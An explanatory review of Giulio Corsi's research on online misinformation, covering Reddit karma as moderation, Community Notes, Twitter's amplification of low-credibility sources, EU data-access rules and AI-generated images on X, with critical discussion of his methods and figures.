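# Giulio Corsi on online misinformation, AI-generated media and the safety of language models

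## Corsi's background and his research on climate misinformation

Giulio Corsi is a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge centre that studies artificial intelligence and its effects on society. He leads its work on epistemic security, a society's ability to protect how people get reliable information and use it to make decisions. Most of his research uses large collections of social media posts to measure how unreliable content spreads and how users respond to it. He started with climate change denial and has since worked on Twitter's algorithm, AI-generated images and the safety of language models.

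An undated University of Cambridge profile lists Corsi as a research associate and head of the epistemic security work stream. *Dr Giulio Corsi*, a page from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, dates from shortly after he submitted his doctoral thesis and describes him as working on the Leverhulme Centre's AI: Futures and Responsibility project.

Demos, a British think tank, defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Elizabeth Seger, who has written with Corsi, gives an example in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), where she imagines an afternoon in London when banking apps fail, queues form at cash machines and the Treasury is in emergency talks, while false reports surge online and nobody knows what started the panic. A bank run is a good example because a bank can fail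 if enough people wrongly believe it is failing.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it becomes disinformation when somebody spreads it in order to deceive. Intent is hard to identify in a dataset of posts, and falsehood is hard to check across millions of them, so researchers tend to judge a post by the website it links to. A low-credibility domain is a website that raters of news sources score as unreliable. Links to these domains are an imperfect measure of false content, because the sites can also carry accurate pages and people may link to them only to mock them. Corsi's early interest was in how other users deal with such posts through community-based moderation, in which users vote on, annotate or correct posts instead of, or alongside, the platform's staff.

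### Climate doubt

Corsi came to the field through climate policy. From September 2018 to November 2021 he held a doctoral studentship in Cambridge's Department of Land Economy, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council and the Cambridge Trust. *Climate Change and Artificial Doubt*, the project's entry in the database of the British research funder UKRI, describes how climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate, while much of the public thinks the science is unsettled. Several scholars had attributed this gap to planned campaigns that manufacture doubt, either by producing junk science or by dwelling on the uncertainties in good science until people trust all of it less. Corsi proposed to study this "noise". He hoped that reducing it would increase public support for climate policy and so speed up regulation.

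By the time Corsi submitted his thesis, its focus had shifted from people who create doubt about climate change to people who challenge them. CSaP describes the thesis as being about how online activism can counter climate misinformation. It also notes his interest in "peer-produced" methods, in which online communities help to scrutinise and moderate the content that circulates among them.

The publication list on the Climate Social Science Network's *Giulio Corsi* page includes one academic paper from these years, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2021. It is an automated content analysis of climate discussions on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, between 2015 and 2019. The other items are press articles with small data analyses. For The Conversation, Corsi (2020) checked a claim popular among climate change deniers, that people who used to say "global warming"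 switched to "climate change" when the planet failed to warm. He counted both terms from 1990 to 2019 in two databases of academic literature, in The Times and The Guardian, and in the articles of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank with ties to the fossil fuel industry that disputes climate science. He found no such switch. Academics preferred "climate change" throughout, the newspapers used the terms interchangeably until 2005, and Heartland used them about equally until 2013.

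Corsi wrote two further articles with Stella Levantesi, an Italian climate journalist. For The New Republic in 2020, they collected 66,561 tweets about climate "realism" and "alarmism" and found that use of the terms had grown by 900% between January 2016 and March 2020, with peaks around speeches by the activist Greta Thunberg. They cautioned that this was not a peer-reviewed study and that they had not compared the rise with the growth of Twitter as a whole. The second article, DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Are Using These Four Major Scare Tactics to Stop Climate Action* (2021), drew on 300,545 tweets with hashtags such as #climatechangehoax. Using a topic model, which is software that groups texts by the words they share, they identified 20,860 tweets with one of four frightening messages: that climate policy would wreck the economy, bring in socialism, take away people's hamburgers, or serve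 a plot for world government. (The article is inconsistent about which message was most common. It puts the economic message at over 40% of these tweets but describes the socialist one as the largest "in terms of both quantity and reach".) Levantesi and Corsi concluded that deniers now attack climate policy more than climate science. A sample built from deniers' own hashtags is a reasonable way to identify their themes, but it can't show how many other people saw these messages or how they reacted.

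### Votes as moderation on Reddit

The response is easier to see on Reddit, which is made up of communities called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who set rules and remove comments. Users vote comments up or down, and Reddit places comments with higher scores above those with lower ones. Strictly, "karma" is the sum of the scores a user has collected over time (*Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities*, 2019), but people also use the word for the score of a single comment. In *Crowdsourcing the Mitigation of disinformation and misinformation* (2024), Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether this voting works as a kind of spontaneous moderation.

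According to a blog summary of the paper, *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation?*, the researchers began with around 2 billion comments and narrowed them to about 9 million on climate change. They matched links against the credibility ratings of IffyNews, a list of unreliable news sites, and found about 23,300 items associated with low-credibility domains, or roughly 0.25% of the climate comments. They compared the karma of these items with that of credible comments. They also compared subreddits with strict and loose moderation, and looked at whether moderators removed the same comments that users voted down.

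Low-credibility comments received less karma. The researchers concluded that users "systematically penalize content deemed as unreliable by the community", and that karma was acting as a moderation system in practice. The penalty was markedly stronger in r/science and r/technology, where users expect evidence, while users of r/TooAfraidToAsk, a subreddit for awkward questions, tended to upvote low-credibility and controversial material. The gap in karma was wide from 2016 to 2019 and shrank between 2020 and 2022, which the researchers thought might reflect a shift in public attention and changes in Reddit's policies.

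Votes don't record people's reasons, so it is unclear how much this reflects the crowd's judgement of accuracy. The obvious alternative explanation is politics. Cornale, Tizzani and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Science in the Climate Change Discussions on Reddit*, gathered 1.3 million posts and 20.3 million comments from 2009 to 2022 and sorted the links in them by type, reliability and political leaning. Of the links to right-leaning sites, 55% in posts and 33% in comments went to sites known for unreliable content, compared with 0.01% and 0.09% of the links to left-leaning sites. Somebody who votes down every right-wing source will therefore penalise many unreliable ones without judging their accuracy. There may be many such voters, since the sources cited in Reddit's climate debate lean somewhat left and environmentalist, according to research described by the University of Exeter.

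Oswald and Bright (2021) studied a subreddit of climate sceptics and found that posts at odds with the group's view got lower scores. Sceptics can therefore vote down a mainstream website just as users of r/science vote down a denialist one. Corsi's result for r/TooAfraidToAsk also fits this pattern. Users seem to enforce their community's existing norms through votes, which is good where the norm is to ask for evidence. The wording "deemed as unreliable by the community" allows this reading, although the reliability ratings came from IffyNews, not the community.

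Comparing reliable and unreliable right-leaning sites within the same subreddit could at least partly separate the two explanations. If both do equally badly, users are voting on politics. The comparison would still need to account for how posters behave. In a 2025 study of Reddit, Hanley and Durumeric found that unreliable news predicts more toxic comments and more hostility between users of different political beliefs. If the people who post such links are also ruder, some of the downvotes are for rudeness.

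Part of what looks like a community's taste may be the work of a few volunteer moderators, who delete comments and whose rules other users learn. An earlier version of the Hanley and Durumeric study, *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023), includes removal rates for individual subreddits. In r/bicycling, moderators had removed 2.01% of comments under links to reliable sites and 19.35% under links to unreliable ones. In r/bitchute, a subreddit named after a video site known for conspiracy content, they had removed 0.50% under unreliable links. Agreement between votes and removals is also weak evidence of accuracy, since ScienceUpFirst's *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, a short account of another study, describes political bias in moderators' removals.

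The decline after 2019 also has more than one possible explanation. *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation?* reports that the overlap between downvoted comments and removed ones shrank over the same years as the karma gap, and the researchers wondered whether community moderation was becoming less effective. But moderators may instead have become quicker. The worst comments would then disappear before many people had voted on them, so their scores would stay near neutral, and both the gap and the overlap would shrink even if users were as strict as ever. Timestamps for votes and removals would distinguish between the two explanations.

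A low score pushes a comment down the page, so presumably fewer people read it, but the score doesn't measure how many do. Some will have seen the comment before the downvotes arrived, and others look for it at the bottom of the thread. Karma scores also don't show whether readers believed the comment. Downvoting plausibly leads to fewer people being misled, but the study measures only disapproval.

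A reader who does come across a voted-down comment will often find no correction beside it. Cornale and colleagues looked at the links people posted in direct reply to other links. Scientific sources made up 26% of the links in replies to posts that linked to science, but only 5% in replies to posts that linked to unreliable sites. Replies to the unreliable links were more likely to cite other unreliable sources than scientific ones.

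That 5% is weak evidence of a failure to correct misinformation in particular, though Cornale and colleagues treat it as bad news. Posts with left-leaning or right-leaning links also drew scientific links about 5% of the time, and scientific sources made up 6.5% of links across all comments in the dataset. The 26% is the unusual figure, and it shows that people cite science mostly to others who have already cited it. A scientific link also isn't always a correction. In r/climateskeptics, 9.4% of the links in comments went to scientific sources, so sceptics use them as well. And people can rebut a claim without linking to anything, which a count of links will miss. Unreliable links did draw longer comments than other kinds, but length doesn't show whether the writers were objecting or agreeing.

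Still, the two studies are consistent. Reddit users often react to a dubious climate source, but they usually just vote on it, which gives later readers no explanation.

### Community Notes

Community Notes is a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. Unlike a downvote, a note explains why a post is misleading. Twitter launched the programme in early 2021 as Birdwatch, and the early version suffered from partisan notes and attempts at manipulation. Corsi later used Community Notes to find AI-generated posts.

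Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, describe how community moderation works now. Automated filters and staff first deal with the most harmful material, such as calls for terrorism or the sexual exploitation of children. For the remaining posts, volunteers who meet the eligibility rules can propose notes, and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. The algorithm uses volunteers' ratings of earlier notes to work out who usually disagrees with whom, and publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it "helpful".

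This rule addresses the problem with karma, which lets a one-sided crowd bury a comment on Reddit on its own. A one-sided group of volunteers on X should not be able to publish a note. But agreement takes time, and Augenstein and colleagues cite an average delay of 15.5 hours before a note appears. Most engagement with a post typically comes early, before anybody has checked it. The evidence on whether crowds are faster than professionals is mixed. In one experiment, groups of 20 to 30 laypeople with diverse politics reached accurate verdicts sooner than experts did. In an analysis of actual notes, the crowd was faster than the fact-checkers in fewer than 6% of cases.

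Coverage suffers for the same reason. Thousands of volunteers could in principle look at far more posts than the 439 professional fact-checking projects that existed worldwide in May 2024, but only a small share of proposed notes ever appears, and only 20% of contributors have written one that reached consensus. Notes on contentious political subjects rarely reach it, even where the facts are clear. Climate change is highly contentious in the United States, where 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat in a 2023 survey that Cornale and colleagues cite. Community Notes would therefore probably do rather badly on climate change, the topic Corsi started from, but this is an inference from how the rule works, and none of these studies measured it for climate posts.

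Volunteers give higher ratings to notes that cite trustworthy or unbiased sources, which is encouraging for accuracy, and many of those sources are professional fact-checks. Augenstein and colleagues point out that note-writers often pick claims that fact-checkers have already examined, or fairly low-risk targets such as scams, and that most volunteers lack the expertise for difficult questions of health, science or economics. Sometimes the answer isn't online and a person has to telephone a witness. They therefore call the choice between volunteers and professionals a false dichotomy. Their review argues for a position, but the dependence of notes on professional work supports it fairly concretely.

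In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using third-party fact-checkers, whom it accused of bias. It has since moved to a system of notes like X's. The fact-checkers dispute the accusation and point to their regular internal and external reviews. If fact-checking organisations shrink as a result of the change, the volunteers who write notes will have fewer reports to cite. Meta also used to stop its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers had labelled false or misleading, but it does not do this for posts with community notes. Unlike a downvoted comment on Reddit, which becomes less visible, a Facebook post with a note can keep circulating as before.

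## Whether Twitter's algorithm favoured unreliable sources in January 2023

Twitter's recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, is the main influence on what each user sees. Corsi asked whether this software gave unreliable sources extra visibility, an effect known as algorithmic amplification. In January 2023 Twitter had just begun to give researchers each tweet's impressions, the number of times users have seen it, and no other platform offered this. In *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, Corsi (2024) used these counts to compare tweets that linked to low-credibility domains with tweets that linked to credible ones. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in the journal EPJ Data Science in March 2024.

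### Data and method

Corsi searched by keyword for English-language tweets from 15 to 29 January 2023. He collected about 2.1 million on COVID-19 and 600,000 on climate change, excluding retweets. Both subjects are divisive and attract a lot of false content. He then looked up the links in a dataset that combines several existing ratings into one score for each of 11,520 domains, from 0 (least credible) to 1 (most credible). He counted scores of 0.4 or less as low credibility and 0.6 or more as high, and excluded those in between. This left 87,769 low-credibility tweets and 187,643 high-credibility ones.

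The Guardian was the most common credible source on both topics. The most common low-credibility domain in the COVID-19 tweets was Rumble, with 13,911 tweets. Rumble is a video-sharing site, so one score for the whole domain is a poor guide to the credibility of any particular video.

Corsi compared the impressions of low-credibility and high-credibility tweets that had similar engagement and came from accounts of similar size, because large accounts get more impressions than small ones whatever they link to. Within each topic, he sorted the tweets into four groups of similar size by engagement (likes, retweets and so on) and four by the author's number of followers, then made the comparison within each of the 16 combinations.

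Corsi drew 1,000 random samples from the data and compared the mean impressions of the two kinds of tweet in each, a method called bootstrapping. The spread of the results indicates how much the answer depends on which tweets were drawn. He used a version that corrects for skewed data, because a few tweets get most of the views.

Even so, one cell can dominate the overall mean. In an invented example, each of the 16 cells holds 100 credible and 100 low-credibility tweets. In 15 cells, the credible tweets average 100 impressions and the low-credibility ones 80. In the top cell, which holds the most popular tweets from the most followed accounts, the credible tweets average 10,000 and the low-credibility ones 13,000. The averages across all 16 cells are 719 and 888, so low-credibility tweets seem to get 23% more impressions, although they did worse in 15 of the 16 cells. A single tweet could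 cause this difference. If 99 of the low-credibility tweets in the top cell got 10,000 impressions and one got 310,000, their average would be 13,000.

### Results

Low-credibility tweets got 19.2% more impressions than credible ones on COVID-19 (about 114 extra per tweet) and 95.8% more on climate change (about 475 extra per tweet). As in the invented example, most of this came from the top cell, where the gap was 30.2% on COVID-19 (3,148 impressions) and 129% on climate change (9,197 impressions).

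If every cell counts equally, the top cell adds about 197 impressions to the average gap on COVID-19 and 575 to the one on climate change. Both figures are larger than the whole gap, which would mean that low-credibility tweets did slightly worse than credible ones in the other 15 cells taken together. Corsi's result is therefore about a minority of very popular posts, as he notes himself. He adds that these posts matter because they account for a large share of what people see on Twitter.

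Low-credibility tweets came out ahead in 97.9% of the climate samples and 84.4% of the COVID-19 samples. The paper then calls this outcome "very rare", which contradicts these figures and is presumably a slip. The climate result is firmer than the COVID-19 result, which would probably fail the usual 95% test of statistical significance because nearly one sample in six went the other way.

When Corsi read the tweets in the top cell, he found mostly conspiratorial posts from large right-wing and far-right outlets. The tweet with the most impressions linked to a Daily Mail article claiming that a British Army unit had spied on critics of lockdown.

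He then added three more variables, one at a time, and recorded how much the gap changed from its baseline, in percentage points. Among tweets that software rated as highly toxic, the gap was 9.9 points wider in one dataset and 15.2 in the other. For right-leaning sources, it was 6 points wider on COVID-19 and 24.3 on climate change, compared with 0.03 and 6 for left-leaning sources.

The largest change by far was for authors with legacy verification, the badge Twitter formerly gave prominent users to protect them from impersonation. For these authors, the gap widened by 155 points on COVID-19 and 138 on climate change. With the baseline gap included, their low-credibility tweets got roughly 2.7 times the impressions of comparable credible ones on COVID-19 and 3.3 times on climate change. Twitter had started selling blue ticks by then, but Corsi checked a sample of 40 accounts and found that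 his data recorded only the old badges.

Corsi suggests that people may have "weaponised" the badge to spread misleading content. Audience size could also explain much of the gap, because a national newspaper with millions of followers and a verified reporter with far fewer can fall into the same follower group. If the verified accounts that linked to low-credibility sites were mostly large outlets, they would have got more impressions even without a badge.

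Corsi's political result comes from comparing unreliable right-leaning sources with reliable right-leaning ones, so it can't show that the right got more visibility than the left. He nevertheless takes it as a sign that the recommender system gave more visibility to right-wing content. The comparison does help to separate politics from reliability, which the Reddit study couldn't do, because the unreliable sources got more visibility than reliable ones on the same side. But Corsi grouped the right and far right together, so the unreliable sources may also have been more extreme.

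### Whether the algorithm caused the gap

The main difficulty is that Corsi matched tweets by engagement, which partly results from impressions, since people can only like a tweet they have seen. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that the algorithm shows two tweets to 10,000 people each, and the credible one gets 200 likes and the dubious one 100. An exact match on engagement would pair the dubious tweet with a different credible tweet that also got 100 likes. At the first credible tweet's rate of liking, that tweet needed only 5,000 views. The dubious tweet now seems to have had twice the visibility it should have, although the algorithm treated the two sources identically.

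The gap Corsi found could therefore mean that people liked unreliable links less often when they saw them. His four engagement groups are much broader than an exact match, which would weaken this effect but not remove it. He concedes that engagement, followers and impressions may affect one another, and asks readers to interpret his conclusion with this in mind. The problem seems more serious than that, because it can produce a gap even if the algorithm treats reliable and unreliable links the same.

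Another weakness is that the top cell has no upper limit, so it could include an account with 50,000 followers and one with five million. (Corsi took logarithms of the counts before grouping them, but this doesn't change the order of the tweets, so the groups are the same.) If the accounts in the cell that linked to Breitbart or the Daily Mail were larger than those that linked to The Guardian, they would have reached more people under any algorithm. Dividing the cell into smaller ones would be a simple check.

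People also see tweets outside the recommender system, through searches, on the author's profile and in the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Impression totals don't separate these views from the ones the algorithm produced. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers need to know what the same people would have seen without it.

### Feeds with and without the algorithm

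Twitter once ran an experiment that could answer this question. When it introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared the groups in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. Elon Musk didn't buy the company until October 2022, so his ownership can't explain the result.

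Researchers outside the company later ran their own experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, by which time Twitter was called X. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the study, and several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. These recordings show what the same person would see at the same moment with the algorithm on and off, a comparison missing from Corsi's data.

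Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3.1% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more likely to appear, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely. Conservative news outlets made up 3.2% of posts in the chronological feed but 1.3% in the algorithmic one, and the share from liberal outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7%.

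The findings on conservative posts fit Corsi's suspicion that the algorithm favoured the right, but the findings on news outlets fit his main result less well. The most visible low-credibility tweets in his data came largely from big right-wing outlets, and six months later the algorithm was showing people fewer posts from outlets of that kind than a chronological feed would have. Neither finding settles whether the algorithm favoured unreliable sources in January 2023, because Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by politics and type of account, not by the credibility of their links. Corsi also points out that Twitter changed its recommender system considerably after that month.

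The experiment also measured people's opinions. Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to share Republican policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

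Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after they turn it off. They also note that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. If their explanation is right, offering a chronological feed changes little for people who have already spent years on the algorithmic one.

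Other researchers use sock puppets, which are accounts they control. Because they choose whom a puppet follows, they can tell which posts the platform has added. *Auditing political exposure bias* used 120 puppets to record X's "For You" feed for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential campaign. About half the posts in that feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. The default feed for new accounts leaned right. Again, this is evidence about politics rather than the reliability of sources, and puppets don't read, like and reply as people do.

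Wang, Huang and colleagues came closest to Corsi's question in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024). In late 2023 they used a browser tool to give 243 users a week of only the algorithmic feed and a week of only the chronological one, in random order. The algorithmic feed contained less news, but the news was slightly more reliable and less extreme. This is a reason not to assume that an algorithm built to increase engagement will favour unreliable sources, but it doesn't refute Corsi, because the study had few users and the recommender system had changed since January.

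A later study gives some support to Corsi's finding. For *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback tracked 195 accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram before the European elections of June 2024. Low-credibility accounts got significantly more engagement or views than high-credibility ones with similar numbers of followers. Science Feedback didn't match posts by engagement, so it avoided the circularity in Corsi's method. But like Corsi, it had no comparison feed, and the low-credibility accounts may simply have had more enthusiastic followers.

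There is now fairly good evidence that Twitter's algorithm has favoured right-wing content, both before and after Musk bought the company. The evidence that it favoured unreliable sources as such is much weaker.

### Transparency and bridging-based ranking

Corsi calls for more transparency as a minimum, because researchers could give clearer causal explanations only with access to the whole system. He adds that "in principle transparency is not enough". His example is Twitter's release of parts of its recommender code in 2023. The release described the architecture, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the "heavy ranker", the neural network that predicts how users will respond to each post and so largely determines what they see. Corsi wants researchers to be able to replicate a recommender system in full so they can audit and stress-test it. He admits that this is difficult, since these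 systems are among the platforms' most valuable property.

His study supports the general point, because its biggest weaknesses come from having to infer what the algorithm did from the outside. But researchers may not need full replication. Gauthier and colleagues learned a good deal about X's algorithm by comparing two feeds, without seeing inside it. If a platform kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, as Twitter once did, and let outside researchers analyse the results, they could answer Corsi's question without the platform revealing its model.

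Corsi also thinks alternatives to ranking by engagement are "worth pursuing", and mentions bridging-based ranking. This would apply the rule behind Community Notes to the feed, promoting posts approved by people who usually disagree rather than those that get the most reactions. Corsi argues that highly toxic posts did especially well when they linked to low-credibility sites, and that angry posts should be less likely to win approval from both sides.

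Corsi didn't test a bridging system, and says the idea needs further research. Gauthier and colleagues do cite an independent experiment on X in which moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down the feed changed how users felt about the other party. But posts that people agree on across a divide aren't necessarily accurate, and a bridging feed might bury accurate posts about climate change, just as Community Notes tends to leave contentious subjects without a note.

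### What researchers can obtain under EU law

Twitter restricted access to its data soon after Corsi collected his, which made the study hard to repeat. The most important attempt to reopen access is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers can also request non-public data, for instance to study the risks of recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

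In principle, a vetted researcher could ask X how many of a post's impressions came from the recommended feed, which would remove one weakness in Corsi's study. That would still be far from the replication he wants. Research under Article 40 must concern systemic risks in the EU, and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, specifies that the data must be limited in scope and necessary for the project. Researchers who had worked on an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators concluded in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained in practice.

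X has been the first test of how firmly the EU will enforce these rules. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists the three breaches X was fined for: its blue tick deceived users, its advertising archive wasn't transparent enough, and it failed to give researchers access to public data.

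*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the failures on data access. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could have and for how long, and used its terms of service to forbid them from collecting data independently.

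The finding on the blue tick overlaps only slightly with Corsi's. The Commission objected that anyone can buy "verified" status, which exposes users to scams and impersonation. It didn't rule on whether the tick gives misleading posts extra reach, and none of the three breaches concerns the amplification of unreliable sources.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising archive and data access. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions on applications, and terms that no longer forbid them to scrape (automatically collect) public data from the site. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that its advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient.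 The announcement doesn't mention the blue tick.

Bekavac and Palmieri welcome the plan but doubt that access alone will be enough. They recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to sock puppet accounts around elections in 2024 and 2025, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, with political posts disappearing at about twice the rate of others. The tools also left out most of the information on how the platforms had treated a post, such as moderation labels and whether they had reduced its visibility.

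These gaps would badly affect a study like Corsi's, which would lose some of the posts that spread widely before disappearing and the signals that could separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's. X's tools may be better, but its commitments don't rule out the same restrictions. The promise on scraping could therefore be the most useful part of the plan, because it would let researchers check the official data against what users see. However, X has promised only not to forbid scraping in its terms, and could still block it technically.

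The fine is still in dispute. X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Musk each brought a case against it in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X at the EU's General Court and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend the decision in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

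## AI-generated images and videos on X, and the rules Corsi recommends

By 2023, anyone could make a convincing fake photograph by typing a description into an image generator. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. In *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) examined synthetic media posted on X from December 2022 to September 2023 and used their findings to advise policymakers.

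### How the researchers found the posts

No reliable method existed for detecting AI-generated images across a whole platform, so the researchers relied on X's users to identify them. They searched the Community Notes that users had written for terms such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated media". They left out terms for openly labelled work, such as #aiart, because they wanted posts that might mislead people. A crawler then recorded each post's views and likes and its author's follower count.

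This produced 682 tweets, which the three researchers checked by hand. They labelled each as political or non-political, as an image or a video, and as coming from an account with or without a verification tick. They excluded 89 tweets that were no longer online, 13 with media that wasn't AI-generated, 9 with no media and 7 with missing data. That should leave 564, but they give the total as 566 in one place and 556 in another, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.

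The 89 missing tweets, 13% of what the search found, are a bigger problem because they may have been more harmful than the rest. Under an undated version of Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy*, the platform is more likely to remove misleading media if immediate harm is likely, and may only label less urgent cases. If X removed the most harmful fakes before the researchers could examine them, the remaining sample is less harmful than what users saw. Some users will also have deleted their own posts, so it's hard to know how large this effect is.

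A tweet also entered the sample only if a volunteer noticed it, suspected AI and wrote a note saying so in words the search looked for. The most convincing fakes are the least likely to be included. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built a much larger collection of notes on misleading images and videos, running to January 2026. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images didn't explicitly mention AI, so a keyword search would probably miss many of them. The hand check couldn't correct this, partly because Corsi and his co-authors followed the consensus of the notes on whether a picture was AI-generated.

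### How common the posts were

The tweets in the sample had over 1.5 billion views in total. The three most viewed pictures, which showed Elon Musk, an imaginary Netflix restaurant and some cats with a hidden message, together had about 208 million views, or nearly 14% of the total.

AI-generated media rose by 393% between February and March 2023, to a peak of just over 0.6% of tweets with notes. Version 5 of the image generator Midjourney came out on 15 March, and within about a week people had used it to make the famous pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest. The share then fell, and stayed at about 0.2% from June to September. The 393% rise implies a share of about 0.12% in February, so the level after the spike was less than double the level before it.

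Total monthly views kept growing after April even though the share didn't, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the growth of Community Notes. To use invented numbers, if volunteers wrote notes on 10,000 tweets in March and 50,000 in September, the number of AI-generated tweets among them would rise from 60 to 100 even if their share fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. The share is a better measure, although it also depends on what volunteers choose to write about, and the attention given to the Pope's jacket may have led them to look for fakes. The study is good evidence of a spike in March 2023 but rather weak evidence of a lasting rise on X as a whole.

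Later data make the lasting rise more convincing. Chrysidis and colleagues collected 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Growth in Community Notes will have inflated these numbers too, but that growth alone wouldn't explain why the volume of conventionally edited media stayed fairly stable. AI-generated videos rose especially fast towards the end of the period, with spikes after the releases of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

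### Politics and harm

Images made up 76.4% of the sample and videos 23.6%. The researchers labelled 59.3% of the tweets non-political, but they give the share as 77% when they discuss policy. This is presumably a slip, since 77% is also the share of viral tweets that contained images. The 77% figure implies that only 23% of the tweets were political, when the correct share is about 41%.

They also write that malicious deepfakes of political figures made up 14% of the data. The codebook has no category for malice or harm, and the researchers say they used no explicit measure of it. The 14% appears to be the share of political videos, since videos made up 23.6% of the sample and 58.2% of them were political, which gives 13.7%. If so, a friendly parody video would count as malicious, because their definition of "political" covers anything that refers to a politician or a political issue, but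 the fake arrest of Trump wouldn't count, because it is an image. Political images were about twice as common as political videos, at roughly 27% of the sample.

Corsi and his co-authors called a tweet viral if its ratio of views to followers was at least ten times the median. They concluded that non-political tweets and tweets with images were "significantly more likely" to go viral, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Non-political tweets made up 64% of viral tweets and 59.3% of all tweets. Tweets with images made up 77% of viral tweets and 76.4% of all tweets, which is practically no difference.

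Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They used a language model to analyze the notes on 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, all with notes that other users had rated helpful. AI-generated posts made up 7.33% of the total. This can't be compared with Corsi's 0.2%, because he didn't restrict his count to posts with helpful notes. Of the AI-generated posts, 38.8% were about politics, close to Corsi's figure, and 18.7% were about entertainment, nearly twice the share among other misleading posts.

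A language model also rated the posts for harm and believability. It rated about 5% of both AI-generated and other posts as highly harmful, which is a better guide to harm than Corsi's 14%. It gave the lowest believability rating to 77% of AI-generated posts, compared with 62% of the others. The researchers had told the model that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered the ratings for both groups. AI-generated posts still got about 12% more impressions and 16% more reposts than other misleading posts, after the researchers adjusted for the account and the content. People apparently don't need to find these pictures believable to share them, which fits Corsi's description of much of the material as humour.

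### Paid verification

Corsi and his colleagues concluded that X's paid blue tick itself adds little visibility. Critics had worried that people who spread misinformation would buy it to reach more users. In the sample, 57% of the users who shared AI-generated media had a tick, and their median views were 744% higher than those of users without one. The gap shrank to 20% when the researchers divided views by followers. They suggested that users with many followers may be more likely to buy a tick.

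The 20% could well be too low. Volunteers are more likely to write notes on posts that many people have seen, so a small account without a tick gets into the sample mainly when one of its posts is widely seen, and that post then has unusually many views per follower. The many unverified posts that hardly anybody saw are missing from the sample. The researchers also counted ticks of every colour, including those for organisations, and checked profiles on the day they labelled the tweet, so some users may have bought a tick after posting.

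After adjusting for followers and other characteristics, Drolsbach and colleagues found that verified accounts got clearly more impressions but fewer likes and reposts. That is what one would expect if X showed these accounts to more people without making them more popular. However, the study's sample is also biased towards posts that volunteers noticed.

### A "threat multiplier" and the case against alarm

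Corsi and his co-authors call generative AI a "threat multiplier", which can make existing threats worse, particularly in wars and elections. They reject the idea that better and more plentiful fakes lead directly to a "misinformation nightmare". How much worse the threats become depends on people's demand for false content, their resilience to it and how platforms spread it.

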